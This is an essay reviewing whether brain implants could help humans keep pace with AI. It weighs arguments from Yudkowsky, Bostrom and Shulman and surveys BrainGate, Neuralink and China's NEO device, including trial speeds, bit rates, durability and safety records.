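In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a response to investors betting on consumer brain implants, Mijail Serruya argues that what matters is how the brain is built. Bonobos have eyes, ears and hands much like ours and, by his account, effectively the same input and output bandwidth. He writes that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo" because its internal architecture differs from ours, including a less elaborate prefrontal cortex and no specialised language circuits.

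The comparison shows that good channels aren't enough to produce human intelligence, but better channels may still help a brain that already has language. Once people had writing, they could work out and remember much more with the same kind of brain. This improvement came from a better interface, and Engelbart would have called it augmentation. But writing gave people a store outside their heads that they could consult at their own pace, so they didn't have to think faster.

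Serruya does think augmentation is possible. He proposes a second substrate with the brain's standard circuits. This is fairly close to Bostrom's whole brain prosthesis, except that it would develop alongside the host brain over time. He is scathing about the simpler idea that tissue in a dish could supply thinking with little effort. In current demonstrations, he says, most of the learning happens in the digital decoder. That is also a problem for Kitamura's plan to enlarge the brain with organoids.

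### Why evolved brains are hard to upgrade

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI for more than twenty years, argued in January 2009 that changing the architecture is hard too. Every part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. Natural selection tested the brain over many generations, but only under the conditions our ancestors lived in, so we shouldn't expect it to keep working if we redesign it.

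Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome have a smaller rear cortex, but their frontal lobes are spared. They often speak early and in complex sentences, and as children they lack the normal fear of strangers, but some never learn basic arithmetic. Drawing on Terrence Deacon's work on brain evolution, Yudkowsky argues that signals from the frontal cortex dominate because the regions that normally balance them are weak. If so, enlarging a healthy person's frontal cortex might upset the balance similarly. The syndrome illustrates the danger, but this explanation may be wrong, and one example can't establish how common the danger is.

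Repeated upgrades would increase the risk. If each had an 80% chance of leaving the mind intact, a series of six would succeed only about 26% of the time. Yudkowsky suspected that the chance would fall with each upgrade, as the brain moved further from the conditions it evolved for.

Bostrom had proposed a related test. If an enhancement has no drawbacks and a simple mutation could produce it, why hasn't evolution already done so? *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008) develops a heuristic of this kind and gives criteria for when we have reason to think we can improve on nature. Many enhancements may qualify, because our ancestors were short of food, babies' heads had to fit through the birth canal, and selection favoured offspring over intelligence. The test is also weak when applied to electronic implants, since no mutation could have produced a silicon chip.

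Yudkowsky's argument applies most to implants meant to improve memory or reasoning, because they have to change how brain regions work together, which is dangerous. A device that reads commands from the motor cortex mostly leaves the brain's internal balance unchanged, so it could still be a better interface.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, responded to people who would rather scan a human brain into a computer and upgrade the copy before anyone builds an AI. He argued that a faithful simulation needs far more computing power than the brain, because it must reproduce every accident of biology that affects thinking. AI developers would therefore have more than a brain's worth of computing power before anyone ran the first copy. But in the same passage, which *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009) reproduces, he wrote that he did "not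 assign strong confidence" to the claim that safe AI is easier than human augmentation, or safer. He added that he might switch jobs if somebody found a better way to augment people.

### When only one half of the hybrid improves

Carl Shulman, who has worked with Bostrom on the prospects for raising human intelligence, made a simpler argument in 2023. Even if a useful hybrid of person and AI existed, AI research would keep improving the machine half while the brain stayed much the same, so the hybrid would soon be effectively an AI system. Shulman thought the available enhancements might let people keep up with AI for a few weeks or months at most.

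Fulbright's ratio illustrates this. If a person and a computer start with equal shares of the work, and the computer's contribution doubles every four months (a rate chosen only for illustration), the person does 11% of the work after one year, 1.5% after two and 0.2% after three. A wider channel to the brain barely changes these figures, because it doesn't speed up the brain. Shulman, too, located the bottleneck in the speed of human thought. He argued that a helpful AI will understand spoken instructions very well, and that nobody should give an AI they don't trust the power to write to their brain.

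The human's 0.2% could still matter most if, as Brin hoped, she supplies the goals. Shulman's argument is strongest where groups compete, because a rival that removes the slow human step gains an advantage.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) compare augmented people to cyborg horses in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that augmented people could no more compete with a superintelligence than cyborg horses built with 1908 technology could have competed with the Model T. Engineers would build a racing car before they built a cyborg horse as fast as one, even if work on the horses had started twenty years earlier, though such a horse is possible in principle.

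The analogy assumes that the animal has to do the running. Vinge imagines something closer to a person driving a car, a combination that for a long time outperformed both horses and driverless cars. His defenders need to explain what the driver will still contribute once the car can steer itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why they expect implants to arrive late. To improve on screens, which already put information into the brain, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills. Scientists are far from knowing the "data format" of thought. If they began to work it out, AI researchers might use the partial results before anyone had built the implant.

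### Smarter people and better decisions

None of these writers opposes augmentation. In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence would be to enhance human biological cognition first. He meant through genetic engineering and better institutions, and he didn't expect either to let people keep up with machines. Enhancement would make AI arrive sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought it better, on balance, to have a more competent humanity in charge of the transition.

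Yudkowsky and Soares likewise want augmentation because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, though they insist it is no substitute for halting AI research. Someone can therefore accept every objection in this debate and still think a modest improvement in human judgement would be extremely valuable. It would have to come before the important decisions about AI and improve people's caution at least as much as their programming skill.

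Implants are not an obvious way to get it. Shulman thought large gains would be hard to achieve in adults, because much of the variation in ability arises during early brain development. Genetic changes can act at that stage, but the children would need decades to grow up. He did see a possible use for interfaces that requires no gain in intelligence. American and Chinese leaders might use them to prove they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. Such a device would have to distinguish what a leader sincerely believes from what she is merely thinking about, which is much harder than decoding attempted speech.

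## BrainGate: twenty years of implants in people with paralysis

The BrainGate programme has placed electrodes in the brains of paralysed people since 2004. The company Cyberkinetics ran the trials for the first five years, then universities and hospitals took over with money from government grants and charities. The programme tries to restore movement and communication, so it doesn't directly test whether an implant would help a healthy person think. But Vinge's and Bostrom's arguments both depend on how fast, accurate and durable a connection to the human brain can be, and BrainGate, the longest-running trial of an implanted BCI, provides the best available record of this.

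### The array and the plug

BrainGate uses the Utah array, a silicon chip four millimetres square with 100 fine electrodes, 96 of which record. The surgeon lays it on the motor cortex, and an air-powered tool pushes the electrodes 1 to 1.5 millimetres into the tissue. Gold wires run from the array to a plug screwed to the skull, which sticks out through the skin. A cable connects the plug to a set of computers. *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface* (Simeral et al., 2021) describes replacing the cable with a wireless transmitter for two men with paralysis, though they still needed the plug. Commercial implants such as Neuralink's have no such plug.

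The hardware has changed little. Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study*, list only two substantial changes up to 2021. Surgeons began implanting two arrays per person in 2013, which raised the number of channels from 96 to 192, and the wireless transmitter came into use in 2017. Some later participants have 256 or 384 channels.

On each channel, the software counts the moments when the voltage drops far enough below its usual level to suggest that a nearby neuron has fired. It also measures the total power in the frequency range where spikes occur, which picks up weaker activity too. A cursor decoder converts these numbers into a speed and direction. To calibrate it, the participant tries to move the cursor towards a target, and the software learns which patterns of activity go with which direction.

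The relationship between neural activity and intention drifts, so a decoder that works today may work badly in a few months. This drift is often slow. In *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* (Hahn, Stein and colleagues, 2025), 8 of the 11 arrays with usable signals kept similar patterns for about a month. When patterns stay similar, researchers can adjust an old decoder instead of asking the user to help train a new one each day.

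Electrodes on the brain's surface may need even less recalibration. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a man with such an implant used six spoken commands for three months without recalibrating the decoder, whose median accuracy was about 91%. However, telling six commands apart is much easier than recognising any word in English, so this result doesn't show that surface signals are more stable.

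### From a cursor to ten fingers

In 2006 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues described the first participants, two men who had received implants three and five years after spinal cord injuries. According to *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review of the field, the first man hit 73–95% of targets with a cursor, taking 2.5 seconds on average to reach one. He could also open email and control a television. The main discovery was that his motor cortex still produced usable commands years after they had stopped reaching his muscles.

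BrainGate researchers extended this to a robotic arm in 2012, and a later participant used the implant to move his own arm through electrical stimulation of the muscles. An arm is harder to control than a cursor because it has to reach in three dimensions and grasp things. But in both cases, the brain signals convey which movement the person is trying to make.

Typing speed is a better measure of progress. In *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath and Nuyujukian, 2017), three people typed by pointing and clicking on letters. Rubin and colleagues put the rate for this method at 30–40 correct characters a minute. *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting* (Willett, Avansino and colleagues, 2021) reports 90 characters a minute from decoding attempts to write letters by hand. A cursor user has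 to steer to each letter and stop on it, whereas each handwritten letter is a quick, distinct movement that the decoder can recognise as a whole.

In 2026 Justin Jude and colleagues applied the same idea to touch typing. *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*, in The Brighter Side of News, explains that participants could attempt to extend, press down or curl each of their ten fingers, which gives 30 movements, enough for the alphabet and some punctuation. One participant, who has a spinal cord injury, reached 110 characters a minute and got 1.6% of words wrong. He needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate the system. The other participant, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, reached 47 characters a minute.

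### How a speech decoder finds the words

People speak much faster than they write, so the fastest decoders work from attempted speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one. Its user, whom UC Davis Health (2026) identifies as Casey Harrell, has ALS, and other people can hardly understand his speech. In 2023 surgeons implanted four arrays with 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that coordinates speech.

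As Harrell tries to talk, the software produces two numbers per electrode every 20 milliseconds. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that he is attempting each of 39 English phonemes, or none. It can also output a "blank", meaning no new sound has started, so a long vowel doesn't come out as several short ones. The blank also lets the researchers train the network on whole sentences without marking exactly when each sound occurs.

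A language model then looks for words that fit both the phonemes and ordinary English. In simplified form, it searches for the sequence of words W that maximises

P(signals | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability of the recorded activity if Harrell were trying to say W. The second is the probability that anyone would say W. Suppose that, for the last word of "I'd like to eat a ...", the network gives "bear" a probability of 0.6 and "pear" 0.4. If "pear" follows those words 1% of the time and "bear" 0.05% of the time, the scores are 0.4% for "pear" and 0.03% for "bear". The decoder prints "pear", although "bear" was the better match to the neural activity.

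Harrell's system uses a simple model of this kind to display words as he goes. When he finishes a sentence, a large language model re-ranks the best candidates, and the final step takes about 1.8 seconds. A synthetic voice modelled on his voice before the illness can then read the sentence aloud.

The language model makes the decoder far more useful, but it also makes mistakes read like normal sentences. One decoded sentence described somebody "creating a video game for killer whales", and Harrell rated it only mostly correct. Only Harrell can tell which part was wrong, so the system prompts him to rate every sentence and lets him correct it.

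Wairagkar and colleagues (2025) turned neural activity directly into a voice. This avoids the wait at the end of a sentence and could in principle convey tone and sounds that aren't words, though there is no language model to correct errors. Kunz and colleagues (2025) studied inner speech, the words people say to themselves without trying to move. Inner speech is closer to private thought than attempted speech is, which raises the question of how users would keep some of it private. But it still consists of words already put together, so even a perfect decoder would miss most of the thinking that produced them.

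### Two years at home

Card and colleagues reported in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) that the system got 99.6% of Harrell's words right on the first day, after half an hour of training, with a vocabulary of 50 words. On the second day they enlarged the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and accuracy was 90.2%. With more training data, the system remained 97.5% accurate more than eight months after surgery.

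At first a researcher had to be there to connect him. Once regulators allowed his carers to do it, his use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. By the end of the study he had used the system for over 3,800 hours and communicated nearly two million words at an average of 56 words a minute. His carers took about 20 minutes to set it up each day, after which it could run for up to 19 hours. He kept a full-time job. His earlier options were a head-controlled mouse, at 6.3 words a minute, and an expert interpreter, at 6.8, so the implant was more than eight times as fast as either.

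The system kept itself calibrated by learning from the sentences Harrell confirmed as correct. The software used two thirds of new sentences for training and the rest for testing, and kept an update only if it improved the test score.

Card and colleagues also report a word accuracy of more than 99%, but Harrell achieved that at about 31 words a minute, not 56, when he copied sentences from a screen while trying to speak aloud. He found it less tiring to mouth words silently, and copied sentences that way at about 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy. In everyday use, 53% of his sentences came out exactly right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% mostly correct, which he said meant that roughly two thirds or more of the words were right.

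His average sentence had nearly 11 words. If errors were independent and every sentence were that long, getting about 94% of words right would make 53% of sentences perfect. This is a rough estimate, since errors come in clusters, but it suggests that everyday accuracy was several percentage points below the headline figure. Fatigue, speed and topic all affected accuracy. People could usually follow what he meant, and he preferred the implant to every other way he had of communicating.

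Harrell mostly selected the system's own large buttons by looking at them and used the implant to control his personal computer. The neural cursor transmitted 2.9 bits a second on a grid of small targets, compared with 0.8 for his gaze. On larger targets, gaze transmitted 2.6 bits a second and the cursor 1.7.

### What the speeds come to in bits

The website Live in the Future gives 62 words a minute for an earlier speech decoder, which Willett and colleagues described in 2023. With six characters to a word, that is

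62 words/min × 6 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 372 bits/min ≈ 6.2 bits/s

The calculation counts each word as six characters, five letters and a space, and uses Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character. It also assumes that every word is correct and that the user can say anything in the language. Errors make the true figure lower.

The same conversion puts the other results on one scale.

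| Year | What the user attempted | Reported speed | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Pointing at letters | 30–40 characters a minute | 0.5–0.7 |
| 2021 | Handwriting | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| 2023 | Speech | 62 words a minute | 6.2 |
| 2026 | Typing with ten fingers | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| 2026 | Speech, at home | 56 words a minute | 5.6 |

A typist at 120 words a minute would score 12 on this scale, about twice as much as the best speech decoder. (Zheng and Meister got 10 because they counted five characters a word.)

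The 2.9 bits a second from Harrell's cursor don't belong in the table. The test had 196 squares, so a correct choice was worth log₂ 196, or 7.6 bits, and he needed to make one about every 2.6 seconds to reach that rate. If he picked letters at that pace, he would convey only about 0.4 bits of English a second.

None of the decoders has reached Zheng and Meister's limit of about ten bits a second, so BrainGate hasn't tested it. So far, implants have been getting closer to the speeds people normally reach with their hands and voices.

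### Better software or better electrodes?

The typing rate more than doubled between the cursor and handwriting studies, although both used the same basic type of array. Much of that gain came from switching to movements that are easier to tell apart and using neural networks to recognise them. Moving to speech also required electrodes in a different part of the motor cortex.

Harrell's case comes closer to isolating the effect of the software, because his electrodes stayed the same. In copying tests his accuracy rose from 97.5% to 99.2%, which cut errors by about two thirds. But over that time the researchers both gathered much more data and switched to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They didn't formally compare the old and new networks, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Daily calibration of his cursor also fell from 17 minutes to 9 after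 a new decoder replaced a simpler one, but again we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the decoder.

More electrodes help too, but each one adds less than the last. Hahn and colleagues measured decoding quality as the ratio of the part of the decoder's output that points at the target to the part that doesn't. This ratio rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each doubling added about the same amount. Starting from 96 electrodes, the first doubling takes 96 more, the second takes another 192, and the third another 384.

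The researchers tested no more than 192 electrodes in any one person, but if the trend continued to 1,024, the best arrays would reach at least 70% of the quality of an able-bodied person using a mouse. They estimate that the weakest usable arrays would need many orders of magnitude more electrodes.

The two typists of 2026 are too few to establish that more electrodes make typing faster. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* reports that the faster had 384 electrodes and the slower 128, and claims that the number of electrodes "maps almost directly to speed". But the two men also have different illnesses, and the slower had electrodes on only one side of the brain, while the faster had them on both.

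Software, training data and the choice of which movement to decode probably account for most of the improvement since 2006. The neural networks and language models in these decoders came out of the same research that is making machines more capable on their own. Better AI will therefore keep improving BCIs, but it is hard to see how this could put BCIs ahead of AI.

### How long the signals last

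A healthy person would be unlikely to accept brain surgery every two years, so durability is very important for enhancement. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn, 2026), the published version of the study of 14 participants, covers 20 arrays and recordings of up to 7.3 years. On average, 35.6% of electrodes picked up spikes, and the share fell by only 7 percentage points during people's participation. Researchers had seen worse results in monkeys, and the reason for the difference is unknown.

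Some arrays did worse than average. Three lost much of their signal in the first year, one of them after the participant's plug struck her headboard. Another had a poor signal from the start, probably because its wires were under tension during surgery. The researchers could test decoding on 14 arrays, and 11 of those gave useful information throughout. A typical array had about a third of the quality of a computer mouse, and the best three peaked at about 71%.

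An array that loses spikes can still work. One participant's array recorded few clear spikes, but the weaker background activity still carried enough information to decode movement well.

Harrell's arrays did much better than average. More than 90% of the electrodes on each array recorded spikes through 19 months, by a similar standard. He joined too late to be in the study of 14, and newer arrays may be better. But another patient with the same operation might get a much poorer signal, and Card and colleagues say they don't know how far one man's results will generalise.

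### How safe the implants have been

Rubin and colleagues followed the first 14 participants for a combined 33 years of implantation. None of the 68 device-related events already mentioned killed anyone, permanently worsened a disability or required removing the device. No participant had an infection inside the skull.

Three participants had seizures. Two, who both had earlier brain injuries, had them four days after surgery. The trial now gives everyone preventive medicine for a week. The third had a prolonged seizure more than 18 months after his operation. Doctors never found the cause, though the seizure activity was weaker near the array than elsewhere. He returned to the research about four months later.

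Removing the implants also carries risks. When surgeons took out one woman's array, a small piece of her cortex came with it, apparently without harming her. They may have left a short wire in another participant because cutting further seemed unsafe.

The safety record is good, but it covers only 14 people. Even if each person had a 19% chance of an infection inside the skull, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none among 14. Deep brain stimulators, which doctors use for Parkinson's disease, have infection rates of about 3–5%, and BrainGate has too little data to show whether its implants' rate is higher or lower.

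A more serious problem with applying these results to healthy people is that all the participants were already severely paralysed. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that an array in the motor cortex might have slightly weakened someone's movement without anybody noticing. Someone who depends on fine hand control, such as a pianist or a surgeon, would notice the same loss.

The review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* also covers the risk that participants will lose functions they may have come to depend on. If Harrell's arrays fail, he loses the way he talks to his family and does his job.

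BrainGate has put implants in at least 17 people, counting the 14 in the safety study, Harrell and the two typists. Rubin and colleagues knew of about 21 others with similar implants at academic centres by April 2022. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* reported in late November 2026 that the American drug regulator had still not approved any BCI for general use.

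### Which steps BrainGate has reached

BrainGate has restored lost abilities. Harrell can hold conversations again, and other participants have typed, used computers and moved robotic arms. For someone who cannot speak or use their hands, these abilities may be worth far more than any gain in speed would be to a healthy person.

BrainGate hasn't produced a better interface in the sense used here. No healthy person has tried the system, and one who did would probably be slower with it than with a keyboard. She would also need surgery, a plug in her head and a cart of computers. A fully implanted version would remove the plug and perhaps the cart, but it would still require surgery.

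The trials also have not shown that the implants improve thinking. Researchers measured how well participants could select targets and produce letters and words, not their memory or reasoning. Someone might think more clearly once he can write notes and talk to colleagues again, but other people can get the same benefit from a keyboard.

With the language model's help, Harrell and his computer produce sentences that neither could produce alone, but that doesn't make them a superior joint system. The computer needs him only to supply what he wants to say, and it would need that however intelligent it became. A user and an implant would reach the fourth step only if they solved some problem better than the computer could by itself, and BrainGate has never tried to test that.

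## Neuralink: the effort to turn implants into a product

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016. Barrow Neurological Institute's *PRIME Study Site Announcement* says the company aims to restore autonomy to patients in the near term and unlock "human potential" in the long term. Musk connects the long-term aim to AI. When American regulators permitted the first human trial in 2023, he called the step especially important because people increasingly feared that AI would replace them, according to Lrytas' *Elono Musko kompanija gavo teisę atlikti pirmuosius smegenų implantų bandymus su žmonėmis* (2023).

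Musk argues that people already use their phones almost as an extra layer of the mind, but that they take in what a phone displays much faster than they can respond with their thumbs. As AI gets faster, someone who needs half a minute to type a request will fall further behind it. Musk thinks an implant with enough bandwidth would let people keep pace, because the AI would then work as an extension of its user.

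The argument fails if people have little more to send than their hands already allow, as Zheng and Meister's estimate of ten bits a second suggests. Even if people do have more to send, Neuralink would still have to build an implant that outperforms hands and voices, and get it into healthy people before AI surpasses them.

### The implant and the robot

Neuralink's N1 implant is about the size of a coin and sits in the skull. It has a rechargeable battery and a radio, so unlike BrainGate's implant, it needs no plug through the skin. According to MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026), it has 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 threads, each thinner than a human hair. The threads run into the motor cortex. A robot called the R1 inserts them because they are too fine for a surgeon to place by hand and must avoid blood vessels.

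BrainGate's array is a stiff chip, while Neuralink's threads can bend as the brain moves. The N1 sends its signals to an app, which decodes them into cursor movements. Users begin by trying to move a hand. According to Neuralink, as reported by Tesla Mag (2026), after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

Aigazine describes a newer version with 128 thinner threads of eight electrodes each, and says the robot now needs about 1.5 seconds per thread instead of 17. That would cut the insertion time from 18 minutes to just over 3. Aigazine isn't a strong source, though, and MeteoWeb still reported 64 threads in November 2026.

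### From one participant to more than thirty

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned down Neuralink's first application. MDLinx's *New neuro tech lets patients type, talk, and game with only their* lists the agency's concerns as the lithium battery, wires that might migrate, and whether surgeons could remove the device safely. The FDA allowed a human study in May 2023, by which time Neuralink was "almost two decades behind" on human implants, according to the neurotechnology strategist JoJo Platt in STAT's *Neuralink can now study its brain implant in humans* (2023).

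Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant in January 2024. Within weeks, many of its threads had pulled out of his brain. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* cites a report that about 870 of the 1,024 electrodes had stopped working. Arbaugh asked whether the team could remove, fix or replace the implant, and they told him they would rather avoid another operation.

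His cursor speed recovered anyway because, as with BrainGate, better software made up for a poorer signal. In Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), his best daily score climbs to about 8 bits a second, drops to about 2, and then returns to about 8. The engineers had changed the software to make more use of the combined activity of many neurons, and had improved the decoder and the user interface. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, on the fan site ElonX, gives a later record of 9.51 bits a second with 15% of the electrodes active.

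For the second participant, the surgeons reduced the brain's movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between implant and brain. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on his case reports no thread retraction. But Musk estimated that only about 400 of the man's electrodes were providing signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says that after the fixes, the signal was better in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh.

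Neuralink had 3 participants by the end of 2024, 21 by 28 January 2026 and more than 30 by 25 November 2026. On that last date, it announced that the FDA had permitted a pivotal trial, which is designed to support an application to sell the device.

Neuralink also said in January 2026 that it had recorded no serious device-related adverse events, evidently not counting the retraction of Arbaugh's threads. Seven of the operations took place in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, so about a third of the participants had lived with the device for less than four months. With only 21 participants, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no serious events even if each person had a 13% chance of one.

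### What eight bits a second means

Neuralink says that able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second, that several of its participants have reached that range, and that one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. These figures come from a game in which one square of a grid lights up and the player has to click on it. The usual formula for the score is

R = log₂ N × (C − E) / t

where N is the number of squares, C and E are the numbers of correct and wrong clicks, and t is the time in seconds. (Some researchers use N − 1, which makes almost no difference on a large grid.)

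Wolpaw's formula treats errors more gently. On a grid of 900 squares, the two compare as follows.

| Clicks that are correct | Grid score, bits per click | Wolpaw's formula, bits per click |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 3.9 |

The grid score subtracts one correct click for every wrong one, much as a typist needs an extra keystroke to delete each mistake. Wolpaw's formula measures how much an observer could learn from the clicks. If half of them are right, the observer still learns a good deal, although nobody could comfortably use a computer that way.

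The grid score mostly measures how precisely someone can point, so a high score doesn't mean fast communication, as was also true of Harrell's cursor in the BrainGate trial. Someone scoring 8 bits a second on 900 squares makes about 49 net correct clicks a minute. If each click picked a letter of English, she would convey only about 0.8 bits a second, though she would probably go faster on a keyboard, which has fewer and larger keys.

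Neuralink's typing claim is more informative. The company says participants who linked letters to imagined finger movements reached up to 40 words a minute, or about 3 or 4 bits a second, depending on whether a word counts as five characters or six. BrainGate's fastest finger typist reached 22 words a minute in Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Neuralink's figure is a best case and is hard to compare without an error rate. It is also below the 56 words a minute of BrainGate's speech decoder, and is a third of an advanced typist's speed.

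Neuralink has restored lost abilities and, by its own figures, brought users' cursor control up to the level of an ordinary mouse. Arbaugh used to depend on a mouth-held stylus that a carer had to put in place, and can now play online games lying in bed. Sebastian Gomez, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. A healthy person who had the surgery would control a cursor about as well as she did before. The N1 also only records brain activity, so it can't send her any of the AI's output.

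An implant that is no faster than a hand could still be worth having if people could use it in addition to their hands. The second participant, Alex, plays shooting games with a joystick held in his mouth. The joystick alone let him either move or aim, but with the implant he can do both at once. However, Neuralink's electrodes sit in the part of the cortex that controls the hand and arm. Alex can't use that area for anything else, but a healthy user would need it to move her own hand. The decoder would have to distinguish between her intentions to move her hand and to control the device, or the surgeon would have to find another area she could spare.

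On 30 October 2026 Musk wrote that Telepathy, Neuralink's name for its first product, would beat the fastest human speech and typing within a few years. Neuralink has given no date or figure for this. Its target for a separate speech trial, VOICE, is 140 words a minute, which is no faster than ordinary conversation.

### Promises and results

Neuralink's plans for 2026 included high-volume production, more automated surgery and a next-generation implant with three times the capability, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The company also planned for its surgical robot to push threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, so surgeons would no longer have to cut the membrane open.

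With about a month of the year left, there was little sign of high volume. Neuralink went from 3 participants to 21 in about thirteen months, or 1.4 a month. If "more than 30" means 31 to 39, it then added 1 to 1.8 a month. A company can build implants faster than regulators let it use them, so slow enrollment doesn't show that the factory is behind schedule.

The other promises also looked unfulfilled. At the end of October, Tesla Mag still listed the 3,000-electrode implant and the route through the dura as future developments. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) still describes surgery to place the implant in the skull, after which the robot inserts the threads.

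Musk's earlier dates slipped too. In 2019 he hoped to have an implant in a patient by the end of 2020, but the first came more than three years after that deadline. In August 2024 he expected eight more implants by the end of the year, and Neuralink completed one. He told the writer Tim Urban in 2017 that people without disabilities might be able to use the technology in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. The first trial excludes healthy volunteers, according to its registry entry on Veeva. In an investor's profile of the company, Contrary Research says voluntary enhancement would come only after the device has proved consistently safe in patients.

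Neuralink eventually did most of the things it had missed deadlines for. A reasonable forecast is that the larger implant will arrive, but a few years after whatever date Musk gives.

### From a pivotal trial to a healthy customer

The first trial, PRIME, was a feasibility study. Its main phase lasts 18 months, with five more years of follow-up (ALS News Today, *Trial of brain-computer interface device for ALS now enrolling*). The pivotal trial, LINK, is for American adults with severe paralysis from ALS. Participants must have a reliable carer and little or no use of their hands, and should expect to commit about 24 months, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). Neuralink did not say in its announcement how many people would take part or when the trial would end (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

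If the results are good, Neuralink can apply for premarket approval, the FDA's route for the riskiest devices. NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from a US commission on biotechnology, puts the review of a novel implant at 12 to 18 months. (The paper also says that new neurological treatments take 11.1 years on average to win approval, but its source for that is a report on drug development.)

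Suppose that LINK starts in January 2027, takes a year to recruit participants, and follows each of them for two years, and that Neuralink then spends six months preparing its application. The FDA would then decide between mid-2031 and early 2032. The recruitment and preparation times are guesses. The FDA might also accept results before every participant has completed the two years, which could bring the decision forward by a year or more.

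Approval would cover people like those in the trial. Neuralink would need new evidence to sell implants to healthy people, because the FDA weighs risks against benefits and healthy people have no lost function to regain. The company took almost three years to get from its first implant to permission for a pivotal trial. If it waited for the first approval and then repeated both stages with healthy volunteers, it would finish around 2040. Running the studies in parallel could save several years. American doctors can legally use an approved device for other purposes, so a healthy person might find a willing surgeon in the early 2030s. Neuralink couldn't advertise that use, however.

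The implant would also have to last. The NSCEB paper claims that many implants tend to fail after the first year. BrainGate's record is much better, with most of the arrays that the researchers could test still useful at the end. Neuralink's oldest implant was less than three years old in November 2026.

### China approved a simpler device first

China's medical regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), approved the first implanted BCI for general sale on 13 March 2026. The device, called NEO, comes from the Shanghai company Neuracle and has only eight sensors, according to Dhawan (2026). The sensors rest on the dura, outside the brain, and the device controls an air-powered glove that helps the user grasp things.

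According to ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026), the approval covers only patients aged 18 to 60 with a spinal cord injury in the neck that was diagnosed more than a year ago and has been stable for at least six months. They must be unable to grasp but still have some use of the upper arm. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports 32 cases in the clinical trial. Surgeons put in the first prescribed implant that July.

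NEO probably won because it attempts so little. Its electrodes don't enter the brain, and a trial can easily measure whether a patient grips an object better. Regulators favor a clear benefit for a defined group of patients, and a device can show that benefit and win quick approval without high bandwidth. A company could sell BCIs successfully for years without getting any closer to what Musk has in mind.

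Chinese policy also helped. In a presentation, NMPA (2025) promised priority guidance for implantable BCIs, and in June 2026 it issued principles for classifying them. A month later, a second Shanghai company, NeuroXess, said that its implant, which sits beneath the dura, had entered a fast-track review (Qi, 2026). China's national insurer gave NEO a billing code within 48 hours of its approval. By contrast, Medicare, the American public insurer for older and disabled people, doesn't currently cover implanted BCIs.

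Synchron, one of Neuralink's American rivals, implants its device without opening the skull. Its surgeons make a cut at the base of the neck and guide the device through blood vessels to the brain (Fortune, 2023). Four people with ALS have used it to control a computer. The surgery is easier to accept than Neuralink's, but electrodes inside a blood vessel pick up only the combined activity of many neurons.

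Paradromics, Matt Angle's company, is pursuing a high data rate. The FDA has allowed it to run a first study in people with impaired speech, beginning with two participants. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits a second, roughly twenty times Neuralink's best cursor scores, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. But the company got the data rate by playing tones to sheep and working out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. This test measured how much the device can record about a sound, which required no decision from the sheep. The delay matters because a decoder that waits longer can make fewer errors, and two devices that produce the same number of words a minute may differ greatly in how well they suit a conversation.

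### How long to a million neurons?

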